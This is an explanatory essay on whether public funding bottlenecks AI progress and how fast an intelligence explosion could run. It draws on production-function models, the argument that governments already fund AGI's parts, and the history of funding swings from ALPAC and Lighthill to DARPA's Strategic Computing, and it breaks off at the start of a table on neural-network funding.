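# Is public funding a bottleneck for AI progress, and what does it mean for the pace of an intelligence explosion?

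## What "bottleneck", "public funding" and "intelligence explosion" mean here

Progress in artificial intelligence depends on researchers, computer chips and the electricity to run them, data, and the money to pay for them. Governments supply some of that money, and private investors supply the rest. Asking whether public funding is a bottleneck means asking whether more or less government spending would change when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, or how fast AI progresses afterward. AGI here means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work at human level or better.

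Forecasters need to know whether public funding is a bottleneck so they can decide which numbers to watch. If money limits research, a government crash programme should bring AGI closer and a collapse of investment should delay it. If chips or ideas are the limit, a forecaster who extrapolates from spending will overestimate both the speedup from a new programme and the delay from a cut. Some people argue that money cannot be the constraint because governments already pay for research on the parts of AGI. That argument is hard to judge while "funding", "bottleneck" and "explosion" each have several meanings.

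### Good's idea and its narrower descendants

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Yudkowsky 2013, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*). Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

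Good discussed cost as early as 1962, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He supposed that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as one at the level of a small lizard, but that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the baby. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and thought it "cheap at the price". On his view, money matters a great deal for reaching human level but rather little for going just beyond it.

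Economists have since defined the term more precisely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for a milder case, in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. (Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run AI, measured in operations or chips.) It also disputes Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because it may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some input other than intelligence runs short. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that growth to infinity in finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster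 than exponential without ever doing this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the term more loosely, to describe decades of scientific and technological development fitting into years or months.

For a question about budgets, the more useful definition of an intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress that occurs because AI does the work of improving AI, so that years of advances take months or less. The infinite version is too strict, because ten years of AI research in six months would upset forecasts whatever happened afterwards. A software-driven intelligence explosion is the case where the gains come only from better algorithms, data and code, on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

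### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits output so strongly that adding other inputs achieves little. Economists make this exact with a production function, a formula for the output that a given mix of inputs yields. Let K stand for the compute that a laboratory uses in research and L for its research labour, whether human or artificial. Then one common form is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

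Y is the amount of effective research, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so researchers can make up for missing chips by designing better experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements, because ideas eventually have to be tested on real hardware. When σ is exactly 1, the formula reduces to the square root of KL. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models AI laboratories with a function from this family but does not fix the two weights at one half.

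Start from K = L = 1, which gives Y = 1 whatever σ is, and then add inputs:

| σ | L × 10, K unchanged | L × 100, K unchanged | Both × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 10 |

The top row shows a bottleneck. At σ = 0.5 the exponent ρ equals −1, and the formula becomes Y = 1/(½/K + ½/L). With compute held at 1, ten times the labour gives an output of 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. However large L grows, the compute term stays at 0.5, so output can never pass 2. Doubling compute from there would raise output to 3.3, whereas doubling labour would raise it to 1.9.

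Any σ below 1 limits how far labour alone can raise output, but the limit may be high. At σ = 0.8 it is 16 times the starting output, and a laboratory might make a great deal of progress before noticing it. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ for AI research fall on both sides of 1, depending on how they model experiments.

### What money buys

Money is an indirect input that does not appear in the formula. It works by buying researchers, chips, power and data, so a lack of it can be a bottleneck only where these are for sale.

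In the favourable case, shown in the last column of the table, a tenfold budget buys ten times as much of both inputs at unchanged prices and yields ten times the research at every value of σ. If chip makers can deliver no more chips this year, the extra money can raise only L, and bidding for chips mostly raises their price. Research then rises to only 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3 times its original level, depending on σ, as in the first column. This smaller gain would mean that funding was no longer the scarce input, not that funding does not matter.

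The answer can also differ between one company and the whole field. Cunningham and colleagues note that a growing AI firm can buy more chips without moving their price much, which is reasonable for a single buyer. But when all the large buyers expand at once, a laboratory that outbids its rival only takes chips the rival would have had, and the total supply changes only as fast as factories and power stations allow. The same paper therefore lists power, capital and broader economic growth as separate factors that may come to constrain compute.

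Lead times set another limit. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) estimates that a massive effort might produce hundreds of world-class supercomputers, but probably not a million in a couple of years. The figures are old, but factories still take time to build, however much money is available. The essay also concedes that some experiments may take a fixed time, however many others run in parallel.

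### Four claims about funding

People who argue about AI funding often slide between four claims:

- Funding exists. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), the company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI.
- Funding is sufficient. The budgets already in place would carry research all the way to AGI even if none of them ever grew again.
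- More funding would help at the margin. With another billion dollars, a laboratory would run this year the experiments that it now plans for next year.
- More public funding would help at the margin. A new public computing centre would let a university group test an idea that no company would have paid to test.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. Funding can exist but be far too small for the task. In 2011, for example, Loosemore called investment in AGI "noticeably weak" compared with other scientific and technological investment, though it was not zero. A project can also have enough money to finish eventually, yet may finish sooner with more.

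Even if more money would speed up AI progress, more public money might not. If a government pays for chips that a company would have bought anyway, and the company gives the money it saved to shareholders, the public spending adds no research. But investors tend to avoid work whose results any competitor could copy, so a modest grant for such work may add more to research than an equal sum of private capital. Private capital here means company profits, equity and debt spent on AI that don't come from a government.

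Saying that money is a bottleneck is a stronger claim than saying that extra money would help. In the bottom row of the table, with ten units of labour and one of compute, compute is not a bottleneck because adding labour works well. Doubling compute would still raise output by about a fifth. So a person can consistently want more money for AI while denying that money is a bottleneck.

### Forms of public funding

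Public funding includes grants, agency research and procurement, which affect research in different ways. Grants pay universities, institutes and sometimes companies to carry out proposed research. Agency research is work that government laboratories do with their own staff and machines. In procurement, the state buys from an AI company, which decides how much of the revenue to spend on research and how much on serving the contract.

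Subsidies cover part of the cost of something that a private firm builds, such as a chip factory or a data centre. Tax relief encourages the same kinds of investment by letting a firm keep money it would otherwise owe. It is easy to overlook because no agency has to list it in an AI budget, and it goes mostly to firms that are already spending. State-owned investors, such as sovereign wealth funds, buy shares or lend money, and they usually expect a return, as private investors do.

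The total depends on what counts as public funding. Counting only grants and agency research gives a much smaller figure than also including procurement, tax relief and sovereign funds, but a dollar in the larger total is less likely to be spent on research. Someone who wants to show that governments do a lot, or little, can partly do so by choosing what to count.

### Date, speed and occurrence

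Money might affect whether an intelligence explosion happens, when it starts, or how fast it runs. Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor, which he offers only as an illustration, helps distinguish these effects. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite bricks. The critical quantity was k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1, so k determines whether there is a chain reaction.

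The speed of a chain reaction also depends on how quickly one generation of neutrons produces the next. In Fermi's pile, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, because a small share of them emerged with a delay. If the undelayed neutrons alone had given the same k, the number would have doubled in a tenth of a second. A larger crew could presumably have stacked the bricks faster and started the reaction at an earlier date, without changing k or the doubling time.

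Funding most plainly affects when an intelligence explosion starts, because until AI can do AI research, somebody must pay for the researchers and chips. Loosemore dates the start from the day an AGI good enough to do AGI research begins doing it, and treats everything earlier as build-up. The futurist Anders Sandberg had listed "investment availability" among the possible limits on how fast intelligence can amplify itself. Loosemore replies that governments and companies will invest heavily once human-level AGI exists. That is plausible and bears on the explosion's speed, but it doesn't show that there will be enough funding in the years before. Loosemore acknowledges this when he asks whether weak investment could prevent anyone from ever building a convincing prototype. He thinks such a "permanent winter" is too unstable to last, but calls his own opinion biased.

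An intelligence explosion could proceed at very different speeds. In the sceptical paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad calculates that an intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad cites, the same growth takes 17.9 months. Ord attributes much of the difference to the generation time, which is how long AI progress takes to go once round the feedback loop. Money can shorten parts of the loop, for instance by paying for more chips so that a training run ends sooner, and it can pay for more copies of the AI that does the research. It does less to shorten other parts, such as building a chip factory.

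By definition, new chips play almost no role in a software-driven explosion, so funding that arrives during the explosion can do little. Earlier funding still matters because it determines how many chips exist when the explosion begins. Funding that went only into better algorithms might therefore bring the explosion forward to a year when the world had fewer chips, making it slower than a later one would be.

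Funding has the least influence on whether an explosion happens at all. Thorstad's main objection to the hypothesis is that good ideas become harder to find. He reports that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that chip makers kept chip performance doubling regularly only through enormous increases in labour and capital. The extra spending sustained steady progress but did not produce an explosion.

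For acceleration to sustain itself, according to Cunningham and colleagues, a one percent improvement in algorithms must raise the rate of further improvement by more than one percent, with outside inputs held fixed. In the simplest version of their model, a bigger budget multiplies the rate of improvement but does not change that percentage response. Where inputs are complements, a bigger budget can also raise the response. With an elasticity of substitution of σ = 0.5, ten units of labour and one of compute, one percent more labour adds only 0.09 percent to output. If compute also rises to ten units, it adds 0.5 percent. Spending on the scarce input could therefore push a feedback loop past the threshold, at least until labour outgrew compute again.

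Money can also become part of the loop. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute, which yields better AI, so Cunningham and colleagues add terms for this to their condition. Private capital fits this loop because investors and customers respond to what AI can do. Public funding would fit it too if it came from a procurement budget that grows as the systems improve, but a fixed annual research grant does not.

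## The argument that governments already fund the parts of AGI

People who think that governments already fund the parts of AGI have in mind fields such as computer vision, language processing, planning, robot control and chip design. On their view an AGI would combine the results of these fields, so it will arrive as they mature, whether or not anyone funds AGI itself. No published author seems to set this components argument out in full. The version below is a reconstruction with four premises:

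1. Engineers can assemble general intelligence from parts such as perception, language, planning, robot control and chips.
2. Governments fund research on each part.
3. They fund it at a level where more money would add little.
4. Progress on the parts carries over to the whole without a separately funded effort to build it.

If all four premises hold, money is not the constraint. Premise 2 is the easiest to accept, at least as a claim that some public money reaches each field. The argument needs premise 3 because a field can receive some money but not enough, and premise 4 because even excellent parts might go unused without funding to combine them.

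### A printed relative of the argument

The closest thing to this argument in print is a reply to a list of factors that might limit the speed of an intelligence explosion. Anders Sandberg sent the list to an email group after a workshop on the subject, asking which factor would matter most. He suggested investment availability, the economic growth rate, gathering empirical information through experiments, software complexity, hardware requirements relative to available hardware, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays.

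Loosemore, writing with the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, answers the points about investment and economic growth together. He predicts heavy investment once human-level AGI exists, but this prediction doesn't cover the years before then. For those years, he points to progress in allied fields, including computer hardware, programming languages, simulation environments, robotics and neuroscience. This progress steadily reduces the effort, and therefore the investment, that an advanced AGI design requires.

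That is close to premise 4, since work in other fields carries over to AGI. But Loosemore makes no claim like premise 3. He does not discuss whether the allied fields have as much money as they can use, or whether that money comes from governments. He also thinks AGI itself gets too little.

His reasoning also allows funding to have a large effect on when AGI arrives. If building AGI would cost eight times what its backers can raise, and progress elsewhere halves the cost every five years, the backers must wait fifteen years to afford it. With eight times the money, they could start immediately, so scarce funding delays AGI by fifteen years but doesn't prevent it.

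Loosemore expects the shortage to end anyway, with an investment boom like the one that spread the internet in the late 1990s. Goertzel calls a likely trigger an "AGI Sputnik moment". LessWrong's *AGI Sputnik Moment* defines this as a demonstration impressive enough to convince the public and private bodies that AGI is feasible, as the Soviet satellite did for space technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (begun around 2014), Tomasik expects such moments well before human-level AI, because companies and militaries would not ignore a system that came close to it. If funding follows progress in this way, a shortage of money is partly a result of slow research as well as a cause. Somebody still has to pay for the demonstration, though, and Goertzel wanted one to raise money for OpenCog, his own AGI project.

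### The view that AGI was short of money

Goertzel has argued roughly the opposite of the components argument. He counted the minimal funding of AGI research, and the difficulty of integrating components, among the real reasons why AGI had not arrived. In 2020 he still named lack of funding as a main obstacle, along with computing infrastructure poorly suited to AGI, according to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020). Mind Matters objected that Microsoft and Google, the companies behind OpenAI and DeepMind, do not lack money and can build different infrastructure if they want it. Goertzel answered that these firms were spending their resources on "intellectual dead ends". He was therefore claiming that the right designs, including his own, lacked money. Adding up budgets can't settle this, because it depends on which designs would have worked.

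A panel of technology investors reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest* reports their discussion at a conference on human-level AI in Prague. The investors wanted their money back within five to ten years and thought AGI was too distant for that, so they called on governments to pay first and let private investors take up whatever proved viable. Futurism adds that no amount of improving systems at one particular task would lead to AGI, which amounts to rejecting premises 1 and 4. Some panelists also suggested that governments give the money to private managers like themselves, a proposal Futurism advises readers to treat with skepticism.

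Private investors funded AGI projects without waiting for governments. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, looked for every active AGI project and found 72, in 37 countries. Private corporations ran about half of them. The four largest were OpenAI, Google's DeepMind and two academic projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The survey found no large government projects. Nine projects had identifiable military connections, mostly through basic research, and many of the academic ones had money from military research agencies such as DARPA in the US. The search relied on public information, mostly in English, so it could have missed a secret programme.

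These findings fit premise 2, since public agencies were supporting basic research relevant to AGI, but they fit premise 4 less well. Dozens of groups had set up separate projects to build a complete AGI, and the largest had more than a hundred times the staff of the smallest. Their founders evidently did not expect AGI to emerge from other people's work on its parts. They may have been wrong, or merely impatient, but anyone making the components argument has to explain why they started these projects.

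### Whether parts make a whole

Premise 1 depends on what counts as a part. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides general intelligence into ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, visual processing and speed. The division comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on which test results correlate.

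That makes the list a good basis for measurement, but it does not follow that engineers could make AGI by building ten devices, one for each ability, and connecting them. The list also differs from the one in premise 1. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills, so robot control is not part of AGI by their definition, and a government could fund robotics generously without directly bringing AGI closer. Chips, which premise 1 also lists, are an input that every ability requires rather than an ability.

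Tomasik gives the best defence of building AGI from parts. As a student he dismissed AI programs as "just a bunch of hacks". Cognitive science changed his mind, because the brain also seemed to combine many simple subcomponents that each looked unintelligent up close. He came to think that broad AI could emerge from a lot of work on narrow AI and "stitching the parts together in the right ways".

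Tomasik also discusses components in his reply to Nick Bostrom, who had suggested that an AI might cross a threshold, such as learning to read well, and then suddenly absorb vastly more material. Tomasik argues that general intelligence has no crucial set of components that must all be in place before any of it works. Evolution has difficulty producing systems that work only when every part is present, so human intelligence probably developed gradually. Partial versions of the components should give partial general intelligence, and human workers or narrow programs can fill the gaps until somebody finds a more general solution.

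The integration objection is that combining the modules may be the hardest step. Suppose, for illustration, that a task passes through ten modules in turn and each gets its step right 95 percent of the time. If nothing corrects the errors, the chain succeeds only about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent per module, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. So a vision module that performs well by the standards of its field can still be too unreliable for a general system. The modules also have to exchange information in a form they can all use, and a researcher with a grant for vision or planning has little reason to work on that.

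Tomasik is probably right that a system can be useful with some parts missing, but completing it may still be expensive. His own example is Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which by his account took fifteen people about four years, using tools that millions of others had developed. The project relied heavily on general progress, but the team still needed a budget. Tomasik also quotes Sandberg's observation that as knowledge grows, a project needs specialists in more areas, which raises the minimum team size. Joining the parts therefore has a minimum cost, however cheap the parts become.

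### What language models show

Large language models changed this dispute, because their developers did not assemble them from a separate module for each ability. They trained general systems in which many abilities improved together. Hendrycks and colleagues gave two of OpenAI's models up to ten points for each ability:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
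| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Seven of the ten scores rose, which makes it hard to argue that OpenAI was at a dead end in 2020, although Goertzel can still point to the zero for memory storage.

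Premise 1 is a poor account of how developers make AI more general. They did not need three research programmes for knowledge, writing and mathematics, and then a fourth to combine these abilities. Much of the combining happened during training, so no team had to design it by hand, which also weakens the integration objection.

The evidence for premise 4 is mixed. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes general progress as improving many abilities at once. Khoja, who co-wrote the ten-part definition, reports that on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8 percent and GPT-5, released fifteen months later, scored 70.8 percent, compared with a human average of 88.9 percent. On MindCube, which tests memory for spatial navigation, the same two models scored 38.8 and 59.7 percent. Some of this improvement may be spillover from better general training.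 But OpenAI had also been adding support for images over these years, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

A version of the integration problem also remained inside these models. Khoja and Hiscott describe a visual reasoning test on which top models did 15 to 40 points better when given the problems as text instead of images. They infer that the models could reason well enough but were held back by weak perception.

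Memory storage, the ability to learn lastingly from new experience, is the clearest case against premise 4. Neither model scored a point for it, while most other abilities improved. A model could appear to remember by drawing on earlier parts of a long conversation, but it started afresh with every new session. Khoja and Hiscott thought that closing this gap would take a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, whereas ordinary engineering would probably close the others. They also reported that the leading AI companies were putting substantial resources into the problem, which means the companies were paying separately for an ability that general progress had not supplied.

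How much one missing part matters depends on how the abilities combine. Hendrycks and colleagues add the ten scores, so a system with no memory storage but perfect scores on everything else would reach 90 percent. Khoja and Hiscott suggest that a system is arguably only as capable as its weakest ability, and by that standard GPT-5 scored zero. In the terms of a production function, adding the scores treats the abilities as substitutes, while using the lowest score treats them as complements. If they are complements, a government could double its spending on language research and achieve very little until somebody solved memory.

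*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more sceptical. It lists six problems that basic research must solve: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Its claim that language models have made no progress on any of them seems too strong. On-the-spot reasoning, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, includes planning and working out unstated rules from feedback, and the score for it rose from zero to seven out of ten. However, the post largely agrees with Khoja and Hiscott on continual learning.

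### Why "funded" does not mean "funded enough"

Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2. Even if an agency spends a hundred million dollars a year on a field, we cannot tell from that figure alone what the next ten million would achieve.

Suppose that the pace of research in a field is proportional to the square root of its budget. Doubling the budget would then make research 41 percent faster, whether the field started with $100 million a year or $1 billion. An extra $100 million would speed up the smaller field by 41 percent but the larger one by only 5 percent. Each extra dollar adds less than the one before, but doubling the budget still helps at any size. More money would add almost nothing only if something else ran out, such as trained researchers, equipment or ideas worth testing. A defender of premise 3 would have to show that this is true of every part on the list.

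The nearest thing to such evidence is a survey of people who worked on AGI. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) asked 21 participants in a 2009 conference how funding of $100 billion a year would change their forecasts. Most did not expect a large benefit. Several thought that so much money would slow the field down, because scholars would turn to fundraising and administration. Many believed that progress required theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers. One argued that AGI would depend on tools developed from earlier tools, and that these would need time to mature even in a crash project. Goertzel and colleagues point out that these people stood to gain most from extra funding, so their doubts were probably sincere.

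The survey is too weak to support premise 3. It was small, and AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that a typing error led some participants to consider $1 billion instead of $100 billion. Forecasts did move by a few years, which is significant when the median respondent gave even odds of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040. Much of the doubt also concerned how a government would spend the money. The journal version of the survey, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), reports that the experts were sceptical of massive funding "especially if it is concentrated in relatively few approaches". Several of them recommended modest sums for a variety of groups, which suggests they thought more money would still help.

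The respondents may also have had the wrong kind of research in mind. According to AI Impacts, a strong majority expected designs that integrate several approaches to contribute more to human-level AGI than any narrow technical approach. Many were judging the value of money for work that needed theorists more than computers, but training large neural networks turned out to need a great many computers.

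At least one part of AGI, audio, seems to have been short of effort in 2025. Khoja and Hiscott suggest that audio abilities lagged because the largest AI companies gave them low priority, not because researchers lacked methods. Their evidence is that Sesame AI, a start-up that makes voice companions, had far better voice models than the leading companies. Known training techniques and better-labelled recordings might have closed much of the gap, and money can buy both. By contrast, the companies were already spending on memory storage and still lacked a solution. Extra money would therefore help some parts more than others, so evidence that one part has enough funding does not show that the rest do.

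Premise 3 also covers only increases in funding. Even where more money would add little, a cut could do serious harm, especially in a field that depends heavily on public grants. Tomasik's view of components is the most favorable to the argument, but he does not accept its conclusion either. He would encourage governments to fund less AI research so that society has more time to prepare, which makes sense only if government funding affects the pace of progress.

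Even if all four premises were true, they would support a conclusion about public grants for the parts, not about money in general. If premise 4 is true, a separate effort to build AGI is unnecessary, but it could still produce AGI sooner. A company with another ten billion dollars might train a better general system next year, and government grants for every useful study of vision and planning would not have paid for that training.

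## What happened when public AI funding rose and fell

Governments have sharply raised and cut AI funding several times. Each swing is only a rough test of whether money was limiting progress, because governments do not cut at random. Researchers call a period of reduced funding and interest an AI winter, a term from a 1984 conference panel. The panelists described a chain reaction in which researchers grow pessimistic, the press follows, funders cut their budgets and serious research ends. On that account, pessimism comes before the cut, so slow progress afterwards may have the same cause as the cut.

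### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

From the mid-1950s the US government paid for research on translating Russian scientific papers by computer. In 1964 the sponsoring agencies had the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to tell them whether the work was worth continuing. ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), put spending over the previous ten years at about $20 million. Its appendix on costs, *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*, attributes $11.9 million to the Defense Department, $6.6 million to the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million to the CIA.

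The official total is probably too high. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, estimates that US research on machine translation received closer to $12–13 million. The total includes money for a British group, a linguistics project only loosely connected with translation, $59,000 for ALPAC itself, and computer equipment that may have accounted for up to two thirds of the Air Force's grants.

The agencies got little usable translation for their money. In one test, people reading unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21 percent slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Human editing improved the output but removed the savings. At the Air Force's translation centre, edited machine translation cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside translators charged $33. ALPAC also noted that a 1954 demonstration had produced more readable English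 than the systems of ten years later. Hutchins objects that this comparison was unfair because the demonstration used a small set of chosen sentences, while the later systems had to translate whatever text they received.

Machine translation was held back more by a lack of knowledge about language than by a lack of money. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, told ALPAC that fully automatic translation would be possible one day, but that it required basic knowledge nobody had. He thought a machine would have to "understand" what it was translating. Once researchers had that knowledge, he did not expect cost to be the obstacle, because computers were improving so fast.

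ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on basic research into language with computers, more than the $2 million a year that the government had averaged on machine translation, even by ALPAC's own count. He argued that researchers had to work on a large scale, because experiments with miniature grammars and dictionaries had misled them. So ALPAC supports premise 3 of the components argument, that more money would add little, only for the attempt to build working translators. It supports the view that more money would add a lot to the underlying research.

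Hutchins credits ALPAC with ending substantial US funding of machine translation for some twenty years. But several projects had ended before ALPAC reported, and the one at Georgetown University, whose system ALPAC criticised, had received no funding since 1963. Others carried on into the 1970s. The University of Texas project stopped in 1975 and resumed in 1978 with money from Siemens, a German company.

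Around 1990, researchers at IBM revived machine translation by abandoning hand-written rules. They used the bilingual proceedings of the Canadian parliament to estimate how likely each English phrase was to correspond to each French one. In 1966, researchers had neither enough machine-readable text nor enough computing power to do this. Steady grants over the next twenty years might still have led someone to the method sooner.

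### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council supported AI mainly at Edinburgh and Sussex. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), a sizeable grant from the council helped establish the Edinburgh department in the 1960s, but by the early 1970s its members were quarrelling, partly over access to computers. Edinburgh wanted to buy a DEC10, the machine that most American AI researchers used. The council's chairman asked the mathematician James Lighthill, who had never worked in AI, for an independent view of the whole field. The council published his survey with four commentaries as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

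Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered practical tasks such as reading handwriting. Category C used computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, the bridge between them, consisted largely of building robots that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job. He saw respectable progress in A and C, although less than people had expected, and was more disappointed by B. He also thought that AI was a single field only if B connected A and C, so his low opinion of B weakened the case for funding AI as a field.

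*What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) quotes Lighthill's view that in theorem proving a "combinatorial explosion" rapidly cancelled any advantage from faster computers. If a program has ten options at every step, looking one step further ahead takes ten times as much computing, so a thousand times as much computing gains only three steps. A bigger computing budget achieves little on such a problem until somebody finds a way to ignore most of the options. Later programs could do this, but they needed both new methods and far more computing than Edinburgh had asked for.

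The *Lighthill Report* led to a massive loss of confidence in AI, according to an overview in its archived edition. The loss extended to the council itself and lasted almost a decade. British support returned on a large scale in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which spent about £350 million on information technology, including AI.

The United States is an imperfect comparison for a country that went through a decade of scarce AI funding, because American funders were also becoming stricter. A law passed in 1969 required the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to fund work with a direct military purpose, and by 1974 money for AI was hard to find there too. The field still grew. The historian Thomas Haigh found that membership of the main American professional group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership does not measure progress, but this growth makes it hard to argue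 that the cuts drove most researchers out of the field.

The British cut also came with other changes. Agar shows that the council steered Lighthill at the outset, so his report was less independent than it appeared. Some of the council's doubts were about how Edinburgh was run. In 1982 Lighthill claimed that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. He was defending himself, but if he was even partly right, the loss of money and the change of management had opposite effects, which can't be separated using Edinburgh's record.

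### Two booms in the 1980s

Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Over ten years the government spent more than $400 million on computers that were supposed to reason and converse with people. The engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine derives what follows from them. To speed this up, they built special computers with many processors working in parallel.

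The computers worked, but the project missed many of its goals and Japanese industry had little use for the results. In 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone. A faster machine could draw conclusions sooner, but people still had to supply the rules, and nobody knew how to write down enough common sense. Ordinary commercial computers were also improving so quickly that specialised machines soon lost much of their advantage.

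The American programme, DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, was bigger. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). DARPA commissioned this history but later withdrew its support, partly because a favourable book would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies. The two historians never got full access to DARPA's records, but they were not writing to please the agency.

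Strategic Computing came close to putting the components argument into practice. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid, with shared infrastructure at the bottom, followed by microelectronics, computer architecture and AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. DARPA planned how each layer would connect to the next rather than assuming that the parts would combine by themselves. It also planned how university researchers would work with industry and how the results would reach the armed forces. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists the intended products: an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army.

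Roland and Shiman conclude that the connection failed and that the programme never achieved its goal of machine intelligence, although it had "some remarkable technological successes". DARPA kept the parts that worked and carried on under the name high performance computing. One product, a planning tool for military logistics, saved enough during the 1991 Gulf War, by a widely repeated estimate, to repay everything DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years.

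Public funding could not have bought enough computing power for deep learning in the 1980s. The neural network that began the deep-learning boom in 2012 trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, which together could do about three trillion arithmetic operations per second. DARPA's planners wanted a machine that would run ten billion instructions per second. If one instruction counts as one operation, that machine would have needed four to five years for the same training. Nobody in the 1980s had the million labelled photographs used to train the network, either.

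DARPA also cut the programme's AI research severely after 1987 because Jack Schwartz, the new head of its computing office, expected other technologies to advance faster. The billion-dollar total therefore overstates what AI received, and a defender of big budgets can argue that AI never got a full ten-year trial.

DARPA's choice of methods is harder to defend. Roland and Shiman mention that a "new connectionism", which modelled computers on networks of neurons, intersected with Strategic Computing in the late 1980s and lost prominence before the programme ended. This approach eventually succeeded. DARPA had the money and knew of the idea, but in 1988 it had no good way to tell that this idea deserved funding more than the others.

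In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of the book, Bowen points out that while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI, Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with virtually no financial support. This comparison makes small budgets look more effective than they are. The web cost little to develop because other public projects had already paid for most of what it needed. Berners-Lee worked at CERN, a physics laboratory funded by European governments, and the web ran on internet technology that DARPA had funded.

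The Japanese, American and British governments in effect made the same bet on AI, so their programmes should not be counted as three separate failures. The American and British programmes were both responses to the Japanese one, and all three governments put much of their AI money into systems of hand-written rules.

### Small grants for neural networks

Neural networks are programs built from many simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. In 1969, a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert helped turn researchers away from neural networks, and large grants for this work were hard to find in the 1970s and early 1980s.

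Geoffrey Hinton began a doctorate on the subject at Edinburgh in 1972, just as Lighthill was finishing his survey. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, wrote one of the four published commentaries on it. Hinton later worked in the United States and moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked relying on military money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a non-profit with government and private donors, gave him a fellowship that left him largely free to do research. In 2004 it began funding a network of researchers under his direction, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Reports put the network's cost at no more than about half a million dollars a year, while Strategic Computing had cost about 200 times as much.

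Canada was only one of several funders. Scientific papers usually acknowledge who paid for the work, and the acknowledgements for some of the main steps before 2012 are mixed:

| Step | Public support | Private or charitable support |
|---|---|---|
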